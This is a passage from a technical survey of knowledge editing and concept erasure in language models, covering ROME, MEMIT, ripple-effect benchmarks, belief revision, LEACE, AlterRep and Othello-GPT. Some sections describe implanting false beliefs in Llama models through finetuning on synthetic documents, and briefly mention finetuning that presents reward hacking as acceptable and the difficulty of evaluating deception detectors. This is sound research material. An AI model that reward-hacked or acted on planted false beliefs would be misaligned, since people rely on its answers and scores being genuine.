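| after ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| after MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The fair comparison for ROME's 7.4% is GPT-J's 40.5% before editing, not 100%, because even the unedited model often failed to combine facts it knew. Editing made these failures much more common. After ROME, the model recalled every link in 84.6% of the chains but answered at most about 9% of those chains correctly (7.4 divided by 84.6).

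Asking the model to write out its steps more than doubled ROME's score. A plausible reason is that the model can then write the edited fact and use it from its own text, much as it would use a fact in the prompt. If the model can produce the edited fact but can't use it without first writing it down, the edit probably didn't change the variable the model normally uses in its reasoning.

### Scores in 2026

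Those results came from the models and editing methods of 2023. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) compared newer methods on RippleEdits in August 2026, using the same 100 edits for each. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| new fact retrieved into the prompt | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| WISE (new facts in a side memory) | 0.34 | 0.14 |
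| AlphaEdit | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| ROME | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| no edit | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Placing the fact in the prompt still works best. On Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit was barely better than leaving the model unedited, and ROME was no better. Singh's protocol differs from that of Cohen and colleagues, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than comparing numbers between the two studies.

Many evaluations score an edit's consequences only if the edit itself succeeded, so each method is tested on a different set of edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns that, for this reason, its own scores cover from 18 to 99 edits out of 100.

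*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) compared ten editors on three models and reported much higher scores. On LLaMA3, AlphaEdit scored 60.5% on logical generalisation and 55.7% on relation specificity, while the paper's own method, JNO, scored 72.1% and 72.4%. But every editor also received a set of related facts, some to update and some to preserve, and edited them together with the main fact. This is a sensible way to repair a model, but a much weaker test of whether one edit spreads by itself, because the experimenters had already worked out some of the consequences and supplied them.

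MQuAKE has a different gap. Singh ran 1,689 questions from MQuAKE and two other benchmarks through a system that could apply a stored edit or ignore it. No question required the system to ignore the edit to answer correctly. An editor that applied its new fact everywhere would lose no points on these questions, so a high score would be evidence of relevance but not of isolation.

### Why some ripples arrive and others don't

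Editing one fact changes weights, some of which other facts also depend on. How far the edit affects other facts may therefore depend on which facts share weights, regardless of how they are logically related.

A short calculation shows how. Let $g_x$ be the gradient of the probability of one answer with respect to the weights, and $g_y$ the gradient for another. The smallest weight change that raises the first probability by a little runs along $g_x$. A small step $\eta g_x$ raises the first probability by about $\eta\|g_x\|^2$ and the second by about $\eta\, g_x \cdot g_y$. The second change, as a fraction of the first, is

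$$\frac{g_x \cdot g_y}{\|g_x\|^2} = \frac{\|g_y\|}{\|g_x\|}\cos(g_x, g_y)$$

Nothing in this formula depends on whether one fact implies the other.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measured the cosine similarity between the gradients for pairs of related facts in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2, using the original answers. They then edited one fact in each pair with ROME or MEMIT. The more similar the gradients, the better the edited model did on related questions whose answers should have changed, with correlations of up to 0.85. They found no significant correlation for questions whose answers should have stayed the same.

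Editing one fact does not always change related facts correctly. After models are edited to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" with "Syria", they also complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a statement and its negation are very similar, so an edit to one carries over to the other. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the models may also answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic", and the gradient for "Syria" is closer to that of the edited fact. Gradient similarity between English and Chinese versions of the same fact is near zero, and edits rarely transfer between them.

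*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found the same problem with negation in both the edit and the question. Edited models tended to answer Y whether the edit was "X is Y" or "X is not Y", and whether the question was "X is" or "X is not". The paper compares this to an adversarial attack, in which an optimiser finds a meaningless shortcut to the target output. The comparison is apt, but some of the failures may come from the models rather than the edits, since a small model that handles negation badly would fail this test even after a perfect edit.

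ROME's own formula points to a similar explanation. ROME stores a new value $v_*$ under a key $k_*$ for the edited subject. For a different subject with key $k$, the formula in the previous section implies that the output of the edited matrix changes by

$$(\hat W - W)k = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - W k_*)$$

The fraction measures how far the two keys overlap. The vector after it is the same for every subject and is the shift that turned "Seattle" into "Paris". A building with an overlapping key therefore gets a weaker push toward Paris, whether or not it is near the Space Needle. For other questions about the Space Needle itself, the key is almost unchanged, so the later layers receive nearly all of $v_*$. But ROME computes $v_*$ to produce the word "Paris", so the model will answer "France" only if later layers happen to derive that from the same vector.

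Overlap between representations predicts where edits cause changes. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a measure called CLaRE, which is the cosine between the representations of two facts before any edit, taken at the last token of each subject in one middle layer. In tests with five editors on three models, using 1,000 pairs of facts for each model, CLaRE's rank correlation with the size of the ripple was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity.

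However, CLaRE predicts how much an answer will change, but not whether it will change correctly. Baser and colleagues measured the shift in the model's output and in the probability of the old answer, so a useful update and a new error of the same size count equally. They also selected pairs to cover a wide range of ripple sizes, which tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample would.

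Editing one fact can change others that have no logical connection to it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, 2024) found that edits mainly disturb facts whose embeddings are similar to the edited fact's. Even the best editor they tested seriously affected 16.51% of unrelated facts.

Huang and colleagues measured both the changes that should follow from an edit and those that should not. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, the model gave the expected new answer for 62.5% of the facts that should have changed. Of all the facts that should have stayed the same, 64.7% were right before the edit and wrong after it. If the edits had changed only one variable, the first figure would be close to 100% and the second close to zero.

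They then grouped the edits by three properties of the related facts. Wanted ripples were most common when the keys of the facts to be updated were moderately close to the edited fact's key, and less common when the keys were very close but the new answers differed. For most editors, they were also more common when training had already tied the facts to the same weights. Unwanted ripples increased when the facts to be preserved had keys close to the edited one, most clearly when those facts were densely packed.

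Huang and colleagues call these patterns correlational, because they measured the properties as they occurred and did not vary them at random. Qin and colleagues give the same caveat about gradient similarity. Facts with similar representations often also have similar subjects and wording, and any of these similarities might account for the ripple effects. Moving two representations apart while holding the rest fixed, then repeating the edit, would be a much better test.

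### How deeply a model holds a new fact

In October 2025, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked whether a model treats an implanted fact like one it learned in ordinary training. They compared three ways of implanting false facts in Llama 3.3 70B:

- **Prompting.** They wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and used the most effective one.
- **AlphaEdit.** They split a description of the false fact and its background into single-sentence claims and edited in each claim.
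- **Synthetic document finetuning.** They trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One of the false facts was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see how far it spread, Slocum and colleagues asked the model for smart oven code, safety advice for bakery kitchens, and an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Even the budget depends on the baking temperature, because an oven that runs hotter wears out sooner.

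Prompting and document finetuning both changed answers to such indirect questions, while AlphaEdit mostly did not. Only the finetuned models kept affirming the fact under pressure. They usually did so both after a warning that recent training had taught them something false and during a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Prompted models often stopped affirming the fact.

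Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to tell true statements from false ones by their representations. After prompting or document finetuning, the probes classified most of the implanted false facts as true and the original facts as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, they searched for a single direction separating implanted falsehoods from true statements. This search detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. They point out that a detectable difference doesn't prove the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary text and the probe may have responded to that.

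Finetuning worked poorly for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model finetuned on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

The methods differed in more than the size of the edit, so the results do not establish that small weight edits give shallow beliefs and large, distributed ones give deep beliefs, though they fit that pattern. The 40,000 documents described the false fact in many settings and spelled out many of its implications, while AlphaEdit received a list of short claims. When Slocum and colleagues finetuned the model on paraphrases of the description instead of varied documents, the fact generalised less well, and they identify the diversity of the documents as a main cause of the method's success. They also used LoRA, which limits the change in each weight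 matrix to low rank, so even the successful edit was small by one of the four meanings of "minimal".

The comparison does show that making an edit small does not make it reach the variable behind a belief. An edit optimised for one prompt can succeed through any small change that produces the target answer. Fewer such shortcuts work across thousands of different documents, so an edit optimised for all of them is more likely to change something that many answers share.

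Even broad training can fail to produce the expected consequences. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) finetuned the same kind of model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. If the model had fully absorbed this, learning to hack rewards should not have made it behave worse in general, but it still did. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a finetuned model may be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts, so checking whether finetuning worked is about as hard as checking what an ordinary model believes.

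Edits that instill deep beliefs can also affect more than the intended fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that finetuning a model on one false fact made it worse at telling real things from invented ones. As an alternative, they trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then put a new false fact in the tag without changing the weights further. On simple questions, a model trained on 10,000 facts treated new facts as its own knowledge 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. It kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, but it abandoned the new fact much more easily under pressure than a model finetuned on that fact alone. A change to the input can therefore have much wider consequences than many weight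 edits do, if the model has been trained to use it.

### Which facts ought to change?

Every score so far depends on someone deciding which answers should change. That decision is often very hard, though it looks easy for the edit that moved the Space Needle. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades under the name of belief revision, the study of how a rational agent should take in new information.

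The classical theory of belief revision, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985, has a principle of minimal change. When new information contradicts an agent's beliefs, the agent should restore consistency by giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value. The principle minimises change to beliefs rather than weights, and the revised beliefs must be consistent. Changing the Space Needle's city to Paris while leaving its country as the United States changes fewer answers than updating both, but it isn't an acceptable revision for anyone who also believes that Paris is in France. An editor that minimises the disturbance to stored keys has no requirement to keep beliefs consistent.

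Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, list twelve open problems with treating model editing as belief revision. One is that a new fact can be true in many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the new fact doesn't determine which.

An ideal Bayesian reasoner would decide by its earlier confidence in each fact. For simplicity, allow only two nationalities. Suppose the reasoner was 99% sure that Obama is American and 99% sure that Trudeau is Canadian, and treated these as independent. Then

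$$P(\text{both American}) = 0.99 \times 0.01, \qquad P(\text{both Canadian}) = 0.01 \times 0.99$$

These products are equal, so after learning that the two are compatriots, it should put the chance that Obama is American at 50%. If it had been 99.9% sure about Obama, the products would be $0.999 \times 0.01$ and $0.001 \times 0.99$, and the chance would be 91%. Two reasoners can thus make the same edit, revise their beliefs perfectly and still disagree about Obama's nationality. One would need to know how confident a language model was before the edit to mark its answer as wrong, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had accounted for such background beliefs.

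Even ordinary benchmark questions have this problem. One example in MQuAKE changes the creator of the film *WALL-E* from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, the eighteenth-century engineer, and moves the headquarters of the University of Glasgow from Glasgow to Beijing. The question is which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters in. Before the edits, the answer was Emeryville, because Stanton worked for Pixar. The expected new answer is Beijing, because the benchmark lists the University of Glasgow as Watt's employer.

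There are at least three ways to imagine a world in which Watt created *WALL-E*:

| What the edit means | Employer of *WALL-E*'s creator | Answer | Marked as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the creator's name changes, and Watt's life stays as it was | University of Glasgow | Beijing | right |
| Watt lived in our time and made films at Pixar | Pixar | Emeryville | wrong |
| Some other James Watt made the film | unknown | "unknown" | wrong |

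The expected answer treats the edit like an intervention. The Pixar answer comes from backtracking, or working out how Watt could have come to make the film. Many people would find the Pixar world more natural, since it doesn't require an animated film from before the invention of cinema. Yet a model that reasoned this way would give the same answer as a model on which the edit had no effect. A cautious answer of "unknown" also fails. This affects RippleEdits too, where non-answers made up 71% of the sampled failures when LLaMA had the new fact in its prompt.

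RippleEdits has a similar difficulty with the edit that makes Nicholas a sibling of Prince. Cohen and colleagues state a rule that siblings have the same mother, and their illustration keeps Prince's mother the same, so Nicholas's would have to change. But the rule would also be satisfied if Prince became a child of Nicholas's mother, and if the two were half-siblings, both could keep the mothers they had. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

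The fact that many possible worlds are compatible with an edit excuses less of the failure than it first appears to, at least for MQuAKE. If the edited model represented a world in which Watt worked at Pixar, it should also answer "Pixar" when asked directly who employed Watt. After editing with ROME, GPT-J gave the benchmark's answer for every separate link in 84.6% of the chains but still failed most of the chained questions, so its answers did not fit any coherent world. The same check could make ripple tests fairer in general if researchers asked several questions that together distinguish the possible worlds and accepted any set of answers that fits one of them.

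Hase and colleagues instead built an artificial dataset for which the correct revision is known. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about people and things, with built-in dependencies, such as where a person studied influencing their occupation. They trained a small language model on the sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to calculate the correct probabilities after each edit. In one case, they changed the university of a woman named Grace Stone Coates, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician.

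Each edit made a rank-one change to certain MLP weight matrices, and the edited model always produced the new fact. When the edit should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, the edited model gave the correct new answer only 1% of the time. Disagreement about possible worlds can't explain these failures, because the Bayesian model had already determined which answer was best.

The language model had 83 million parameters and had memorised more than 90% of the facts in its training data, so it may have stored Coates's occupation directly and never inferred it from her university. If so, there was no link for the edit to act through, and the 1% reflects the model's causal structure as much as the edit. Hase and colleagues accept that their model lacked basic logical skills and that a larger one might do better.

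Slocum and colleagues reduced the ambiguity by describing the intended world in more detail, over several paragraphs. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of the year might change, or some other mechanism might preserve it. The descriptions could settle such questions before training began. But the model no longer has to work out the consequences that the experimenter writes into the training documents. To learn whether the edit reached a variable that the model reasons from, the experimenter has to leave some consequences out of the documents and ask the model about those.

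## Does erasing or flipping a concept show that a model uses it?

Researchers can also look for causal variables without changing any weights, by editing a concept in a model's activations while it runs. They first train a probe to read the concept, such as a word's part of speech, from the representations at one layer. They then make the smallest change to those representations that stops the probe from reading the concept (erasing) or makes it read a different value (flipping), and run the later layers as usual. If the model's answers change, they conclude that the model uses the concept.

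### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to find out which grammatical properties BERT relies on when it predicts words. Their erasure method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe with weights $w$ and removes each representation's component along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

This is the shortest edit that brings $w \cdot h$ to zero. Another probe can usually still read the property from other directions, so INLP trains a new probe, removes its direction, and repeats until the probes do little better than always guessing the most common value.

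Removing enough directions would damage any model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word from its final representations, which have 768 dimensions.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before | Directions removed | Words right, no edit | Words right, random removal | Words right, property erased |
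|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (grammatical role) | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

Erasing part of speech lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions did. The result for dependency labels is much harder to interpret, because INLP removed nearly the whole representation and random removal lowered accuracy almost as much. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the erased labels as an extra input and retrained the part after the edit. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so erasing dependency labels had also removed other information.

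A probe identified whether a word starts a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer, yet erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have finished using it. The result also depends on whether the input includes the word BERT has to predict, as it did for the results in the table. When they hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, erasing the phrase-start information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random removal did.

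### The nearest erasure

INLP needs so many steps partly because it removes the filter, the direction used to read a concept, rather than the pattern, the direction in which the concept shows up. In the earlier example, $h = (s + n,\; n)$, a probe with weights $(1, -1)$ computes $s$. Removing its direction leaves both activations equal to $n + s/2$. If $s$ and $n$ are independent and average zero, a second probe can still partly predict $s$ from these activations. Removing the second probe's direction sets both activations to zero, so INLP destroys $n$ as well as $s$.

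Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to erase a concept in one step. They prove that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average representation, which is equivalent to every activation having zero covariance with the class labels. LEACE is the linear map that achieves this with the smallest average edit. For representations $X$ and labels $Z$, both shifted to have mean zero, it solves

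$$\min_P\; \mathbb{E}\,\|PX - X\|_M^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(PX, Z) = 0$$

where $M$ is the inner product that defines length. The solution is

$$P^* = I - W^+ (W\Sigma_{XZ})(W\Sigma_{XZ})^+ W$$

Here $\Sigma_{XZ}$ holds the covariances between activations and labels, $W$ is the whitening matrix (the inverse square root of the activations' covariance $\Sigma$), and $^+$ marks a pseudoinverse, which acts as an inverse even for matrices that don't have one. For a concept with two values, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ reduces to a single vector $c$, and the edit becomes

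$$h' = h - \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} h}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}\;c$$

The fraction measures the concept with the filter $\Sigma^{-1}c$, and the edit subtracts that amount of the pattern $c$. In the worked example, this turns $(s + n,\; n)$ into $(n,\; n)$, which erases $s$ and leaves $n$ unchanged.

The matrix $M$ doesn't appear in the solution, so LEACE is the nearest erasure under every inner product. The smallest edit that raises a single score, however, depends on the inner product. Erasure requires every coordinate of the edited activations to have zero covariance with $Z$, and changing one coordinate more can't make up for changing another too little. If we choose axes that suit $M$, the squared distance is a weighted sum of the squared changes along each axis. We can minimise each term separately, so the weights make no difference. An edit that raises a score by $t$ has to satisfy only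 $w \cdot \delta = t$, so a larger change along one axis can make up for a smaller change along another, and $M$ determines which combination is smallest.

LEACE still depends on the dataset, through $c$ and $\Sigma$. If $s$ and $n$ are correlated, $n$ helps to predict $s$, so any complete linear erasure of $s$ has to change $n$ as well. Suppose $n$ rises by 0.5 on average when $s$ rises by 1, and a representation has $s = 2$ and $n = 3$. LEACE then sets $s$ to 0 and changes $n$ to 2. If the model's output is $s + 2n$, it falls from 8 to 4, whereas setting only $s$ to 0 would lower it to 6.

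Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with both methods, editing one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and still didn't erase the concept completely, while LEACE removed 17. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only mild effects before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. The two methods therefore lead to different conclusions about where BERT uses part of speech.

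They also used LEACE to erase part of speech at every layer of larger models. In the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, this raised prediction error from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no effect. An older method that ignores correlations between activations raised it to 3.16, so using that method alone would have overstated the importance of part of speech. Even LEACE may have done unintended damage. It raised Pythia-12B's error to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of a predictor based only on token frequencies. A model that had lost only part of speech should at least match that predictor.

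### Flipping a concept

Erasing a concept the model uses should make its predictions worse, but so would many other kinds of damage. Flipping a concept lets researchers predict a specific error. In "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", the hidden verb should be "is", to agree with "skater". The relative clause "the officers love" describes the skater. If flipping made BERT treat the hidden verb as part of that clause, BERT should wrongly prefer "are", to agree with "officers".

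Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, tested this prediction with a method called AlterRep. They used INLP to find eight perpendicular directions $w_i$, each of length 1, that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. If $h_N$ is the part of the representation that lies outside these directions, AlterRep produces two versions of it:

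$$h^{\pm} = h_N \pm \alpha \sum_i |w_i \cdot h|\; w_i$$

All eight probes classify $h^+$ as inside a relative clause and $h^-$ as outside one. With $\alpha = 1$, each component either keeps its value or changes sign. Ravfogel and colleagues used $\alpha = 4$, which also makes the components four times as large, so their edit is confined to a few directions but isn't the smallest that would flip the classification. Other values of $\alpha$ gave similar trends. To keep information about singular and plural out of the eight directions, they trained the probes only on past-tense sentences, where most verbs have the same singular and plural form.

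In the middle layers of BERT-base, $h^+$ raised the probability of choosing the wrong verb form by up to 14 percentage points, from about 8%. The opposite edit, $h^-$, lowered it by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error. But BERT had little room to improve, and on sentences it got wrong before the edit, $h^-$ lowered the error probability by up to 16 points.

This result is much stronger because neither edit had a significant effect on sentences that should not have changed. If both nouns are plural, or if there is no relative clause, moving the verb across the clause boundary shouldn't affect its form. An edit that simply damaged the representation would probably have caused errors in those sentences too. Edits along random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly.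 Probes could read the clause boundary at every layer, but the edits worked as predicted only in the middle layers, so, as in amnesic probing, information was often present without having the predicted effect.

In 2026, Gaintseva and colleagues extended LEACE from erasing concepts to switching them. Their LEACE-Switch finds the smallest average edit that reverses a concept's covariance with the representation:

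$$\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Z) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z)$$

The solution subtracts exactly twice as much as LEACE does. But this swaps the concept in both directions, so an edit that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. Their more general method, MidSteer, gives the two concepts separate labels and requires $\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Z_1) = \mathrm{Cov}(X, Z_2)$. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the covariances of the representation with the two labels, the edit is

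$$h' = h + \frac{c_1^\top \Sigma^{-1} h}{c_1^\top \Sigma^{-1} c_1}\,(c_2 - c_1)$$

MidSteer measures how strongly the first concept is present and replaces that amount of its pattern with the second concept's pattern. If $c_2$ is zero, MidSteer reduces to LEACE. Its requirement also applies to each coordinate separately, so by the same argument it is the smallest edit that makes the switch, whichever inner product is used to measure the edit's size.

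Gaintseva and colleagues tried LEACE-Switch and MidSteer on the image generator SDXL and scored how well its images matched the words "horse" and "motorcycle". On prompts for a horse, both methods raised the motorcycle score from 49 to about 69. On prompts for a motorcycle, LEACE-Switch lowered that score from 71 to 53, while MidSteer left it at 71. The experiment shows that MidSteer gives good control over the images, but it is weaker evidence about how SDXL normally draws a horse. Ravfogel and colleagues could use a grammatical rule to predict what else their edit should change, and this experiment has no equivalent rule.

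### Othello-GPT

Othello is a board game in which players capture their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line between two of their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. After training on random legal games, the model gave an illegal move as its top prediction only 0.01% of the time.

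Li and colleagues trained nonlinear probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time. To flip one disc, they adjusted a representation $x$ by gradient descent until the probe read the altered board $B'$:

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's output, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The same computation can produce an adversarial attack on the probe, so the edit might have changed the probe's reading without affecting the model's play. Li and colleagues could test this because the rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on the altered board. For a board with $N$ legal moves, they took the model's top $N$ predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed.

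| Altered board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| can occur in legal play (1,000 cases) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| cannot occur in legal play (1,000 cases) | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The Othello experiment is the strongest case for this approach. The edit targeted one square, and the model's predictions then matched the altered board almost perfectly. If the edit had also flipped other discs, the predictions would often have contained more errors. The model can't have memorised the answers for impossible boards, because those boards never occurred in its training games.

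To change even one square, Li and colleagues had to repeat the edit at five layers in a row, because later layers also take in information from earlier moves, which the edit leaves unchanged. In one example, the layer right after the first edit restored the disc's original colour.

Linear probes did much worse, with error rates above 20%, so the model appeared to represent the board nonlinearly. Neel Nanda suggested in a 2023 blog post that the representation might be linear after all. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that linear probes were about 75% accurate when they labelled discs as black or white, but up to 99.5% accurate when they labelled them as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and which moves are legal depends on which discs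 belong to the player who is moving. A disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. If we write each of these as +1 or −1, colour is their product, which a weighted sum of the two can't compute.

With these labels, a linear edit at a single layer was enough to move the model's predictions toward those for another board. The edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, even though the probes were most accurate there. The board was also readable in a one-layer model, but editing it did not change that model's predictions in the expected way.

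### Concepts that change together

In Othello, Li and colleagues had an exact rule for what should change and what should stay the same. Most concepts in ordinary text have no such rule and are correlated with many others. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued that much of an intervention's effect may come from damage to correlated properties. A probe trained on correlated data can rely partly on a second property, and removing the probe's direction then damages that property too. According to Belrose and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues also showed, in theory and in experiments, that INLP damages useful parts of the representation outside the erased concept's directions.

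In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) made such side effects visible by converting edited representations back into text. They edited the gender in representations of short biographies and trained a second model to reconstruct the text. Changing female to male made "he's" and "Mr" more common, but it also made "developer" more common and "classrooms" less common. Changing male to female often removed doctors' titles, turning "Dr." into "Ms". The reconstruction introduces some changes of its own, so they compared the results with reconstructions of unedited representations.

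*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that erasing one of two correlated concepts forces an unwelcome choice. In the paper's main example, a model represents chest X-rays, some of which show a collapsed lung. The concept to erase is whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung. About 39% of the images with a collapsed lung show a tube, compared with 1% of the others.

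Let $q$ be the share of images with a collapsed lung. Write $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the average representations of images with and without one, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ for the shares of each that show a tube, and $c_1$ and $c_0$ for the covariances between representation and tube within each group. The overall covariance between the representation and the tube is

$$(1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

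LEACE makes this sum zero. Tubes are more common in patients with a collapsed lung, so $\rho_1 - \rho_0$ isn't zero. If a linear probe can still detect a collapsed lung, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ isn't zero either. Then $c_0$ and $c_1$ can't both be zero, because their terms have to cancel the last one. The erasure must therefore either remove all linear information about the collapsed lung or leave the tube linearly readable among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues call the second outcome conditional leakage.

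They measured it as the chance that an image with a tube ranks above one without when both patients have the same diagnosis (0.5 is guessing). LEACE lowered this score only from 0.870 to 0.771, although a linear probe that ignored the diagnosis did no better than guessing on the data used to fit LEACE. On the same kind of score, linear detection of a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731.

He and colleagues were concerned with privacy, not with whether a model uses the tube. But anyone who uses erasure to test for use could mistake the drop in detection for proof that the diagnosis relied on tubes. Detection also fell from 0.886 to 0.808 when neither of the two images being compared showed a tube. A tube can't help to tell those images apart, so the erasure probably removed information about the lung itself.

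Their solution, TC-LEACE, erases the tube separately within each diagnosis. This restored linear detection of a collapsed lung to 0.865, with about as much leakage as LEACE. The same approach would fix the worked example. Among inputs with equal $n$, the representation varies with $s$ only along $(1, 0)$, so erasing $s$ within those groups leaves $n$ unchanged even if $s$ and $n$ are correlated in the dataset. But the experimenter must already know about $n$ and have labels for it.

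### Incomplete edits

LEACE guarantees only that linear probes will fail to recover a concept, but a network's later layers are nonlinear. He and colleagues also erased attributes such as smiling from representations of faces. On new images, linear probes scored 0.54 to 0.55 at recovering the attribute, while small nonlinear networks scored 0.86 to 0.90. A model whose behaviour survives linear erasure may therefore still be using a nonlinear encoding of the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues likewise treat a failed linear edit as weaker evidence than a successful one.

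Canby and colleagues measure completeness (how thoroughly an edit changed a concept) by comparing a probe's output after the edit with the output it should give. Suppose they flip a subject from singular to plural. The probe should then give plural a probability of 1, so if it gives 0.8, completeness is 0.8. If they had tried to erase the subject's number instead, the probe should give singular and plural a probability of 0.5 each. An output of 0.8 is 0.3 away from that, out of a possible 0.5, so completeness would be 0.4. They measure selectivity by comparing the probe's outputs for another property before and after the edit. They trained these probes on data in which the two properties were independent, to keep the probes from using one property to predict the other.

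In a comparison of two erasure methods, INLP and RLACE, with four flipping methods, including AlterRep, every flipping method was more complete and more reliable overall than either erasure method at every layer of BERT. Linear edits were more reliable in later layers, and nonlinear edits in early and middle layers. More reliable methods also changed the model's behaviour more, which suggests that some weak effects reported after erasure occurred because the edit was poor, not because the model didn't use the concept.

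Canby and colleagues think critics have generalised too far from the failures of erasure. Earlier critics tested only linear erasure, and they asked whether someone could retrain a model to use the information left behind, rather than whether the existing model already uses it.

Completeness and selectivity still depend on probes, whereas RAVEL's Cause and Iso scores come from the model's answers. The three shortest of the four edits to Paris in the first section's table would lose points on Iso, the score for leaving other attributes alone, because they also raise the score for Japanese. But RAVEL can detect side effects only on the attributes its questions cover. If those questions left out language, the scores would give no reason to prefer the one edit that isolated the country.

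## Why can a small learned edit have a larger effect than the whole state?

A probe can decode a concept differently from how the model does, so an edit that changes the probe's output may not change what the model uses. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains the edit on the model's answers, without a probe. Editing along the directions it finds often changes those answers more than copying the entire representation does, which is puzzling because the entire representation includes those directions.

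### Distributed alignment search

Patching can test whether a network follows a hypothesised algorithm, but the experimenter has to know which activations hold each of the algorithm's variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for variables spread over many neurons, each of which may also carry other variables.

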